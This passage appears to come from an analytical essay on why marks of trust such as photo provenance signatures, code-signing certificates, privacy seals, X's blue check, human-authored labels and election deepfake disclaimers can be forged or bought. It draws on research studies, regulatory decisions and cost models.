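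Even an exact match doesn't show that the record is true. Microsoft can vouch for the record when its own servers generate and sign an image, because it controls the whole process. But a camera maker sells the signing device to people who might misuse it. The report therefore concludes that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high confidence, and calls for secure hardware inside the device. On a PC, such hardware can usually stop the owner from copying a signing key, but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key. Phones offer better protection because their operating systems isolate programs and can detect tampering.

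Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is. A checking tool could then warn users about a picture from a poorly protected camera, but C2PA had not yet decided how tools should display this when Microsoft's report was published.

Secure hardware would probably not have stopped Horshack. The request to sign his pug picture came from one of the camera's own features, so the camera would have signed it even if its key had been well protected. To catch such mistakes before release, Heise proposes that C2PA's members test one another's new firmware, even if this delays a launch. Nikon's rivals have a reason to take part, because readers who hear that a signed photograph was fake may not remember which company made the camera.

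## Signed software and the trade in signing certificates

Windows checks the signature on a program when someone downloads and runs it, while few readers check the signature on a photograph. Software has also carried signatures for much longer than photographs have, so criminals have had time to learn how to get them. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (*Certified Malware*, 2017) found a malicious program signed as early as 2003.

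A developer signs a program much as a camera signs a picture, and attaches a certificate that names the publisher.

### What a developer gains from signing

When a program requests administrator rights, Windows shows the publisher's name, or warns that the publisher is unknown if the program has no valid signature. SmartScreen, a Microsoft filter, checks programs downloaded from the web and warns about those it doesn't recognise. Windows has required signatures on drivers, the programs that control hardware, since Vista. Some antivirus products treat signed files more leniently to avoid false alarms, and Symantec "strongly" advised developers to sign for this reason.

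An honest developer who removed a program's signature would only frighten customers, so the signature doesn't need to be hard to remove. But developers mainly sign the files that will be checked. Kim and colleagues examined 25 million cases in which one program downloaded or installed another, and both files were signed in only 12% of them. Good practice is to sign the installed files too, but Windows mainly checked the installer.

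An unsigned program usually triggers a warning, which users can click through. Most malware authors therefore didn't sign their programs. Only about one in 67 of the files that Symantec's products had flagged carried a signature.

In 2017, SmartScreen also warned users about correctly signed programs if it had no record of the publisher, according to *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018). A publisher earned a good reputation as many people installed its programs without trouble. An Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which required stricter identity checks and a hardware token to hold the key, came with a good reputation from the start. These rules meant that honest new publishers' first customers saw a warning, but also that a forger needed a signer with a history.

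### How certificate authorities check identity

For *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the policies of well-known certificate authorities and asked them how they check applicants. The authorities often look a company up in government registers and international business databases to confirm that it exists and is operating.

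These records are more reliable in some countries than in others. Armenia and Vietnam were among the top three countries for abused certificates issued to invented companies, but ranked 85th and 48th for signing legitimate software. Even a perfect register shows only that a company exists, not that the applicant works there. In 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to be an employee.

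Companies that don't make software are easier to impersonate, because they have no certificate of their own and no reason to watch for one issued in their name. One certificate that Kim and colleagues found on malware was in the name of a Korean delivery company.

### How malware came to carry valid signatures

For their 2017 study, Kim and colleagues started with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers. They removed adware and other programs that are merely unwanted, then kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products called malicious. This left 325 pieces of signed malware, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

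The researchers inferred how the criminals had obtained each certificate from what else it had signed. If it had also signed legitimate programs, someone had probably stolen the key from a real developer, but if it had signed only malware, the criminals had probably deceived the authority into issuing it. The researchers classified 72 certificates as stolen, 22 as obtained by impersonating a real company or person, and five as obtained through shell companies. Eight of the developers whose keys seemed to have been stolen replied to the researchers' emails, and five had not known about the abuse. One said every developer in the company could use the machines that stored the keys.

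Most of the other 136 files had signatures copied from other programs. Any proper check rejects a copied signature, as Windows did, but antivirus products were less reliable. When the researchers copied old signatures onto five known pieces of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), 34 products missed at least one file that they had caught unsigned. Forging the mark took almost no effort for a criminal who only needed to get past one of those products.

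### Certificates for sale

Kozák and colleagues searched 28 internet forums and dozens of other sites for people selling signing certificates. They found four main sellers, who all claimed their certificates were new and came straight from an authority. In 2017 an ordinary certificate typically cost $350 to $500, and an EV certificate $2,500 to $3,000. Buyers of EV certificates were mailed a hardware token containing the key.

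One seller opened an online shop in August 2017, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them. These figures cover one shop and exclude EV certificates and private sales.

The researchers had good evidence that criminals used these certificates. The seller had said that all the certificates named British companies. In a separate collection of signed malware, five certificates issued during the 104 days named a British company and came from Thawte, one of the shop's two listed authorities. Each was issued on a day when the shop added a Thawte certificate to its stock. The companies were young, some registered only about a month before, and most had nothing to do with software.

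That collection contained 14,221 correctly signed pieces of malware and 1,163 certificates. Around 60% of the certificates in its largest cluster of related malware had signed something malicious within a month of issue. Thieves would likely steal keys at any point in a certificate's life, so this early misuse suggests that criminals were by then mostly buying certificates made for them. The 2017 study had found mostly stolen keys, but its malware dated from 2014 or earlier. Buying is also easier to do on a large scale, since a thief has to break into a new company for each key.

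Some sellers also offered certificates with an established reputation. One charged $800 for a certificate that SmartScreen already trusted, twice the price of one without a history. Another estimated that earning that trust took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless programs. If that estimate is right, the extra $400 came to 13 to 20 cents per installation. SmartScreen had made forgery more expensive, but sellers could still manufacture a good record at a price buyers would pay.

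The practice also undermined the method of the 2017 study, because a certificate used to sign both benign programs and malware may now belong to a criminal who was building a reputation rather than to a victim of theft.

### Why revocation often fails

Sellers told customers not to worry about revocation, because it usually "takes ages". Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured the delay in *The Broken Shield*. They downloaded 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded 2,617 newly revoked certificates. For 254 of them, they could find malware and the date antivirus companies first had evidence of it.

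Certificate authorities were supposed to revoke an abused certificate within seven days of learning of the abuse, unless its owner gave a good reason to wait. The median delay between the first evidence of abuse and revocation was 38 days, and the average was 171. Some of that time may have passed before the authority learned of the abuse. But the sample included only certificates that were eventually revoked, so it makes revocation look more effective than it was.

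To estimate how many abused certificates remained undiscovered, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source finds $n_1$ abused certificates, another finds $n_2$, and $p$ appear in both, then the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{p}.$$

The researchers estimated the number of abused certificates from the overlap between data from Symantec and data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. For example, two lists of 300 certificates with 100 in common would suggest a total of 900. The researchers estimated that between about 1,000 and 1,800 abused certificates were in use and unrevoked in a typical week, 2.7 times as many as the two sources had seen. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

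An authority that revokes a certificate must also choose the date from which the revocation takes effect. As with photographs, revocation doesn't affect a signature whose trusted timestamp is earlier than that date. Authorities chose too late a date for 62 certificates, so the signatures on 402 pieces of malware remained valid.

When the key belongs to a real developer, an early revocation date can invalidate legitimate programs. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, carried a signature made with a key stolen from a Taiwanese chip company. The authority revoked the certificate from the day the worm was signed, which also invalidated the programs the company had signed after that day. Nikon faced a similar problem with its cameras. A certificate bought for malware is easier to revoke, because usually no legitimate programs depend on it. In the 2017 study, authorities had revoked 15%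 of the stolen certificates, 41% of those obtained by impersonation and four of the five issued to shell companies.

More recent data show little overall improvement. Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017 and the latest from 2024. Recognised authorities had issued 11,797 of the certificates used to sign malware and had revoked 18% of them, compared with 24% in the 2017 study. The newer study counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flagged it, so it may include more doubtful cases. But 91,346 of its malware files passed Microsoft's signature check.

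Sometimes the authority can no longer revoke a certificate. By default, Windows requires the authority's revocation list to be signed by the same intermediate certificate that issued the bad one. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that certificate's key. The signature on timestamped malware then stays valid indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues call these unrevocable certificates "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the abused, unrevoked certificates met the conditions for becoming one.

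Criminals also return for more certificates under slightly different names. They change "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, swap a capital I for a lower-case l, or insert an invisible character. In one case Sectigo, a large certificate authority, revoked two certificates, then issued 16 more to the same attacker and eventually revoked seven of those.

### Certificates that last three days

Microsoft's cloud signing service, Artifact Signing, issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. A developer proves its identity to Microsoft and signs through the service. In data ending in 2024, Zhao and colleagues found remarkably little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company was very good at preventing it.

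By May 2025 a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was selling signatures made with the service. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks. It set up hundreds of cloud accounts and subscriptions and obtained more than 1,000 certificates. Customers uploaded their malware to a website and got it back signed. From February 2026 they could use a ready-made virtual machine instead. One customer had the group sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, then advertised them to people searching for the real program.

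Microsoft had tracked the group since September 2025, and in May 2026 it shut down the website and revoked the certificates. CyberScoop reports that the service had by then supplied ransomware groups for at least a year, and that Microsoft needed a court order to dismantle it.

Short lifetimes did limit how many valid certificates the group had at once. If it obtained 1,000 certificates evenly over a year and each lasted three days, only about eight were valid at any time. A shop that sold 12 one-year certificates a month, like the one in 2017, would have had more than 140 unexpired ones in circulation after a year. Fox Tempest had to keep requesting new certificates from Microsoft, which could refuse each time.

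A short lifetime limits how long a criminal can sign malware with a certificate, but a program signed and timestamped before the certificate expires can remain valid years later. Microsoft therefore still had to revoke certificates that had already expired. Revoking a short-lived certificate does less harm to legitimate software, though. If a thief misuses an honest developer's account for one afternoon, the authority can revoke that certificate from the moment it was issued and invalidate at most three days of the developer's own work.

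Cutting the maximum lifetime of certificates from three years to one would do much less. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the abused certificates that criminals had obtained directly from authorities already lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those on honest software. Criminals expect to lose the certificate, so they don't pay for a longer one. A one-year limit would mainly inconvenience honest developers, although it would also give anyone who steals their keys less time to use them.

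The abuse continued after the action against Fox Tempest. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (November 2026), an analysis written by an AI agent for a small malware blog, describes a program disguised as a phone photo and signed with a three-day Microsoft certificate in the name of an audio-visual company. Microsoft has since revoked the certificate.

Other criminals have attacked the certificate authorities themselves. In April 2026 an attacker sent DigiCert's support team malware disguised as a customer's screenshot, then used the infected computer to enter an internal support portal and obtain EV certificates, according to SecurityWeek. Some of the certificates were used to sign malware. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that DigiCert revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovering them and backdated the revocation to the day of issue. That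 is much faster than the median of 38 days in 2017, though DigiCert was responding to a break-in at its own systems and didn't have to wait for an outsider's report.

### What the price of a certificate shows

Forgers buy a mark only if they expect to gain more than they pay for it, so the black-market price is a minimum estimate of what the signature was worth to them. That price is also most of $F$, the cost of forgery, for anyone who can't deceive an authority without help.

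| What the buyer received | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | $350–$500 | 2017 |
| Certificate with a SmartScreen reputation | $800 | 2017 |
| EV certificate | $2,500–$3,000 | 2017 |
| Access to Fox Tempest's signing service | $5,000–$9,000 | 2026 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Microsoft doesn't say how many files a customer could sign, and the higher prices also bought a better place in the queue. Prices alone also can't show whether certificates have become harder to get or more useful. But some criminals now think signing their malware is worth at least $5,000.

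An honest developer pays DigiCert $539 for an ordinary one-year certificate, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is slightly more than most criminals paid in 2017. The purchase price alone therefore didn't separate honest holders from forgers, so the difference has to come from how quickly forgers lose their certificates. The honest developer pays about $1.50 a day. A criminal who pays $400 and loses the certificate after 38 days pays about $11 a day, and one who loses it after seven days pays $57. The comparison is rough, since criminals can use a certificate before anyone notices the malware, but it shows that faster revocation can raise the cost of forgery several times over without any change in the identity checks.

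Raising the official price of certificates would hurt honest developers at least as much as it would hurt criminals. Zhao and colleagues compared ten large certificate authorities and found no significant relationship between an authority's prices and how many of its certificates criminals abused. Ten authorities are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The price of a certificate, like the cost of a stolen camera key, matters less to a criminal who can spread it over many victims. A ransomware group that expects a large payment from a single company can also afford $5,000. The price mainly excludes criminals who expect to earn little, which may be one reason so much malware is unsigned.

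### What a signature still does when criminals can buy one

The name on a certificate is a poor guide to who wrote the program. *Five layers deep* (Rogue Authority, 2026) describes malware that carried an EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice, which was probably another victim.

A signer's name can still be a warning if it has no connection to the product. *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026) describes this mismatch as one of the most common patterns seen by the blog's writers, who have reported more than 2,500 pieces of signed malware. Few users would wonder why a chiropractor had signed a file that came with an advertising contract, but security software could be designed to flag such mismatches.

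The certificate also names the authority that issued it, usually correctly. Researchers can count how often each authority's certificates are used to sign malware and report the abuse to the issuer, a company with a reputation to protect. After Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to the 20 most affected authorities, Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust confirmed the abuse and revoked certificates.

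Signatures also connect files that otherwise look unrelated. A criminal can alter a program slightly for each victim so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it, but defenders can block every copy signed with the same certificate at once. Sectigo did this by revoking the certificate on the fake PDF viewer back to the day of issue, which invalidated every signature made with it, including any on malware that nobody had yet found. With unsigned malware, defenders have to identify each version separately.

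## Privacy seals, verified accounts and human-made labels

Developers pay the certificate authorities that check their identity. Websites similarly pay the companies that sell them seals of approval, which gives those companies a reason to be lenient. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that such a company earns money from each certificate it issues and nothing from turning an applicant away.

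TRUSTe was the best-known of these issuers in the 2000s. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for its privacy seal, which they displayed on registration and checkout pages to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay had the seal.

### Certified sites that deserved less trust

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether visitors could learn anything useful from the seal. He looked up which of about half a million of the most popular websites TRUSTe had certified. For the sites' actual behavior, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived there. The robots also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

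Edelman made the same comparison for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a long-established American body that handles complaints about companies.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
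| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have more than halved their estimate of the odds that a site was trustworthy when they saw the seal, though most certified sites were still trustworthy.

The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's customers had more complicated websites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. When he included only sites with downloads or email forms, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

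TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had appeared on its customer list through a database error. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The objection about privacy is partly right, because TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict what software a site offered or how many emails it sent. A site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. MaxMoolah, a certified site, promised "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers, and an email address submitted to it received 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies, and TRUSTe's rules mainly required a site to disclose such practices. But few visitors would have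 guessed that a site with a privacy seal could do this, and Edelman argues that people took the seal as a general sign of good business practice.

### Why the worst sites wanted the seal most

Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. It arises when people know something about themselves that the other side of a deal can't see, and those who are worst for the other side are most eager to take part. For example, people who expect to live a long time are more likely to buy annuities, so insurers have to pay their customers for longer than average.

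Suppose a seal costs $3,000 a year and the issuer approves everyone who pays. A famous bookshop has 100,000 visitors a year, most of whom already trust it. The seal would persuade another 500 to register, each worth $4 to the shop. The shop doesn't buy the seal because the $2,000 gain is less than the fee. A site that spreads spyware has just as many visitors, but they are wary of it. The seal would persuade 5,000 of them to register, each worth $1 to the site, so it would gain $5,000 and buys the seal.

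A mark can separate honest holders from forgers if it costs forgers more, but here both sites pay the same price and the spyware site gains more from the seal. Raising the fee can make the seal less reliable, because both sites would buy it at $1,000 but only the spyware site would at $3,000. The issuer could fix this by examining applicants, but it would then lose the spyware site's fee.

According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two of its customers' certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Esther Dyson, a co-founder of TRUSTe, said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

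If visitors had understood all this, they would have ignored the seal and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so a seal can live for years on the good name of its first holders. TRUSTe began with reputable companies that wanted to show regulators that the industry could police itself. He reconstructed its membership from archived web pages:

| Date | Certified sites | Share untrustworthy |
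|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| November 2004 | 1,172 | 3.0% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

These percentages are lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, apparently because they also include members outside the list of popular sites. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that each had always been as trustworthy as it was when SiteAdvisor tested it. The early years may look better than they were, because a bad site that closed in 2001 could not be tested.

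### A stricter seal, and a settlement

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified up to $7,000 a year. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' reports about themselves, but BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local branch of the BBB, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules.

Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, while about seven would have failed at the rate for other sites. The difference could be luck, and none of Edelman's regressions showed a statistically significant benefit. Still, BBBOnLine seems to have avoided TRUSTe's problem while taking money from the same kind of customer. Being paid by the holders of its seal tempts an issuer to be lenient, but one with strict rules and a reputation to protect can resist.

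Strict review kept BBBOnLine's privacy programme small. It had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in total, and eventually closed to new applicants. The BBB also had a seal for general reliability, with some 50,000 members, whom it reviewed less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy. In November 2014 it announced a settlement with TRUSTe. According to the FTC, TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not make its customers stop describing it as a non-profit.

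TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. That is less than $200 for each missed check, while a customer might pay thousands of dollars a year for the seal. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, and it forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. Inside Privacy, a law blog, noted that the order mentioned no consequences for the companies that had held the seals.

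### How the blue check became a subscription

Twitter introduced its blue check mark in 2009, after people had impersonated celebrities on the site. Staff granted the mark only after confirming that a well-known person or organisation controlled the account. Armangau (2025) notes that the holder paid nothing. Twitter bore the cost, and the mark let users tell which accounts were real.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on November 9 the company began selling the check to subscribers for $7.99 a month. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), impersonators then bought checks for accounts in the names of Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter suspended sales after two days.

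The company resumed sales in December and now required an account to be at least 90 days old, with a confirmed phone number and no recent changes to its profile. In the spring of 2023 Twitter began removing the check from people it had verified under the old system, unless they subscribed. The company renamed itself X that July and later added optional verification of subscribers' government identity documents.

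These changes made the mark less reliable, because impostors could now buy it and genuine public figures who didn't want to pay lost it. A missing check had once been a reason to doubt an account in a famous actor's name, but now it might only mean that the actor hadn't subscribed.

X's subscribers benefited from thirteen years of identity checks on other people, much as TRUSTe's later customers had benefited from the reputation of its first members. In a survey that the European Commission cites, more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the check mark still required proof of identity. The same researchers examined data on 2.85 million accounts and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies had become more likely to get the check mark after the change. They suspected that some of these accounts were deliberately exploiting the confusion.

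A fee deters some abuse, since a spammer with 10,000 accounts would pay about $80,000 a month to give them all a check. But a fraudster who poses as a travel company's customer service needs only one account and one victim, and X users have complained of this kind of fraud. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that $8 would also be trivial for governments that run manipulation campaigns.

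### The European Commission's case against X

In December 2025 the European Commission decided that X's checkmark broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, which bans designs that deceive users. X had replaced the identity check but kept almost the same badge, and anyone who clicked on it still read that the account was "verified".

X told the Commission that software compared each applicant's name and picture with those of existing verified accounts, and that people then looked for signs of impersonation. The Commission divided the reviewers' working hours by the number of applications and got an average of 53 to 79 seconds per application. Users had to click three times to reach an explanation of what the badge meant. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might wrongly think the company had verified a subscriber's identity. The Commission also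 noted that X profited from the misunderstanding, because the badge's old meaning helped sell subscriptions.

The Commission did not object to charging for a badge as such. It pointed out that Meta also sells one on Facebook and Instagram, but only to people who show government photo ID. It wrote that the law doesn't require X to verify anyone. X could presumably have kept selling its badge if it had stopped calling subscribers "verified".

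X replied that users knew about the change from news reports and its own announcements. It called the survey small, American and too early to be relevant, and pointed out that the old system had also made mistakes. In 2021 Twitter opened verification to more users, then stopped because demand was high and it had verified some fake accounts.

The Commission answered that most of the news coverage had been in English and had faded by early 2024, while X has more than 100 million users across the EU. But the Commission had not tested how European users understood the badge, and an early assessment by Germany's regulator had described X's explanations as transparent, so there is little evidence of how many Europeans misunderstood it. The Commission's better argument is that it didn't need to show how many were misled, because X was telling users that it had verified accounts when it had not.

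X also argued that the new policy was meant to reduce fake accounts. The Commission doubted this and replied that even a real reduction would not justify the word "verified", since impostors could still get the badge. A weak check can give users some useful evidence, provided the label doesn't imply a stronger check.

The fine was €120 million, of which €45 million was for the check mark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. X proposed changes to the badge in March 2026, and the Commission said it would assess them, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026). In July the Commission accepted a plan from X, but the measures listed in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) cover only advertising and data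 access.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, accusing the Commission of regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the decision in court.

### What buyers pay for human work

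A blue check is supposed to show who runs an account, which a passport can help establish. A label saying that a person wrote a novel or painted a picture is harder to check, because the work was done in private and the finished piece may not show who or what made it.

There is good evidence that people value work more when they know a human made it. McGurk and Khachaturov summarise experiments in which a "handmade" label made products seem more valuable, and others in which people rated the same picture more highly when told that a human had made it. They also describe auctions run by Mandel and Imas, in which participants did best by bidding what a work was worth to them. Participants bid less for art that they believed involved AI, and even slight AI involvement reduced bids out of proportion to its role.

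These experiments measure what people will pay when they believe the label, not what they would pay in a market where buyers have read about fakes. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly regard Cara, an online portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, as early evidence that a separate market for human art is forming, but not as evidence that buyers will keep paying more.

The contamination effect also changes who is most tempted to lie. Suppose readers would pay $20 for a novel written entirely by a person, $13 if AI drafted one chapter and $12 if AI drafted all of it. An author who used AI for one chapter gains $7 a copy by hiding it, while one who used it throughout gains $8. The first author can also hide it more easily, and may not feel that the label is false. The first false "human-made" labels may therefore come mostly from people who did most of the work themselves.

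An honest author in her position has no good option, because a label that allows only "human" or "AI" doesn't describe her book. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether a person's judgment, authorship or responsibility is essential to what the buyer is paying for. A reader who buys a memoir for the author's own account of her life might not mind if software corrected the grammar, but would mind if it invented the memories. The test is sensible but harder to apply than a ban on AI, and two issuers could easily disagree about the same book.

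McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish work that people value for its human origin from work they value because someone is answerable for it, such as a doctor's diagnosis or an engineer's approval of a bridge. The second kind is easier to certify, because an issuer that can't establish who wrote a text could still establish who takes responsibility for it. A patient can check that a doctor is licensed, and a doctor who signs a careless diagnosis can be liable for it whether or not AI helped to write it.

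### Declarations instead of inspections

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. An author signs a licence agreement declaring that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. The Guild then lets the author use the mark and lists the book in a public database. It relies on the declaration and doesn't independently check how the author wrote the book.

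This is at least as light as TRUSTe's approach, but the Guild's members have a reason to want the rules enforced, even against a colleague. The Guild represents authors, and those who write their own books lose if others put the mark on AI-generated ones. TRUSTe sold seals to companies that mostly had no stake in one another's honesty.

| Mark | Who pays the issuer | What the issuer checks | What a dishonest holder risks |
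|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's privacy seal | The certified websites | Mainly the site's own account of its practices | Loss of the seal, which happened twice in ten years |
| X's blue check | The subscribers | Phone number, payment card and signs of impersonation | Loss of the check |
| "Human Authored" | Authors, whose dues help to fund the Guild | A signed declaration | Loss of the licence, and possibly a lawsuit |

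The main argument for light checks is the possibility of a lawsuit. The Guild has registered its mark as a trademark, so it can sue anyone who uses the mark without permission, and an author who signs a false declaration has broken a contract. The designer of a home-made "no AI" badge has much less to enforce. In terms of the forger's calculation, the Guild accepts a low chance $p$ of catching a false claim and relies on a large loss $L$ for anyone it catches.

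Light checks are also cheap, which helps honest holders. Suppose that reading an author's drafts and interviewing the author costs $500, and that the mark brings in an extra $2,000 for a typical book. The investigation would take a quarter of the benefit. For a poetry collection that earns only an extra $300 from the mark, it would cost more than the mark brings in. BBBOnLine's small membership suggests that strict checks can keep honest people from getting a mark, and when few honest people have one, buyers can't infer much about those who don't.

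The threat of a lawsuit works only if someone discovers the lie. With a book, that might take a leaked chat log or an AI prompt left in the published text. If outsiders expose one false claim in 100, an author who would gain $2,000 by lying will be deterred only if they expect to lose more than $200,000 when caught, which few novelists could pay.

Random audits would be a cheap improvement, costing an average of $25 a book if the issuer investigated one book in 20. If the audits caught every false claim they examined, the loss needed to deter the same author would fall to $40,000. An established novelist could well lose that much from a ruined reputation and a cancelled contract. Someone who publishes hundreds of AI-generated books under invented names would not, and could reapply under another name, as criminals do when they lose a signing certificate. To prevent this, the issuer would need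 to verify each applicant's identity, which costs far less than finding out how they wrote the book.

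## Labels that bring legal protection

The Authors Guild relies on the law to punish people who misuse its mark, but a legislature can also use the law to give people a reason to keep a mark. A *safe-harbour label* gives its holder legal protection or permission for as long as it is in place. For example, many US states restrict election adverts that attribute invented words to a politician unless the adverts carry a disclaimer, so a campaign that removes the disclaimer loses its permission to run the advert.

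A newspaper keeps a camera record because readers trust it, whereas a campaign keeps a disclaimer to avoid a penalty. If an unlabelled advert has a chance $q$ of bringing a penalty $L$, the disclaimer is worth

$$B = qL.$$

The campaign keeps it if $qL > C$, and most of $C$ is the harm the disclaimer does to the campaign's standing with voters.

### A Californian law, clause by clause

Governor Newsom signed California's AB 2839 on September 17, 2024. The law restricted deceptive election content but let satirists publish it with a label. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan", sued the day it was signed.

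| Clause | What AB 2839 provided |
|---|---|
| Who it covered | Anyone who knowingly distributed the content, including social media users who shared it, if they knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was |
| What it restricted | Realistic fakes of a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, if likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances |
| Wording of the label | "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" (or "image" or "audio") |
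| Size of the label | At least as large as the largest other text on screen, for the whole video |
| Time window | From 120 days before an election, and up to 60 days after it for fakes about election officials or voting equipment |
| Penalty | Damages, legal costs and a court order to stop, in a lawsuit that anyone who received the content could bring |

The last clause made $q$ unusually high because everyone who saw one of Kohls's videos could sue him, as he complained to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

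AB 2839 offered this label only for satire, so an ordinary attack advert could not use it. A separate Californian law, AB 2355, covers political committees and, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, requires the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence."

### How many states offer the label

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, and courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other 26 states require a disclosure. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* (2026) had counted 28 states with such laws in January, including any that courts had blocked.

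Colorado and Utah require details such as who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. That is closer to a full provenance record than the single sentence most states accept.

Many of the laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election. A video released before that period can still be circulating when people vote.

### What the disclaimer costs a campaign

In 2024 Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested how voters react to these disclaimers. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* relays a Washington Post account of the experiment. More than 1,000 people watched adverts by fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without, then rated how trustworthy the candidates were, how truthful the adverts were and how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Participants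 found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their adverts carried the disclaimer.

In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said the result that most surprised him came from attack adverts. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the advert had no label, but adding one lowered their rating of the attacker and not of the target. A campaign that labels its attack adverts as the law requires may therefore do itself more harm than good.

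A later study suggests that the penalty also falls on adverts that aren't deceptive. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, the trade body for people who make campaign adverts, added disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos. Viewers became more suspicious of the message even when the video contained no AI-generated material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The consultants have an interest in looser rules, but their result agrees with Brennen's.

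The trust penalty also gives campaigns a reason to read the law narrowly. A cautious lawyer might put the disclaimer on every advert made or edited with an AI tool, because an unnecessary label brings no fine. The campaign would then lose trust even when the tool had only removed a lamp post from the background.

The damage may be smaller for real politicians. Viewers knew Brennen's fictional candidates only from the advert, while most voters already have a view of the main parties. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) report a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans. People strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI, but a party that used AI deceptively lost little of its popularity. They concluded that public opinion alone would not deter parties from such tactics.

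### Whether the penalty outweighs the cost

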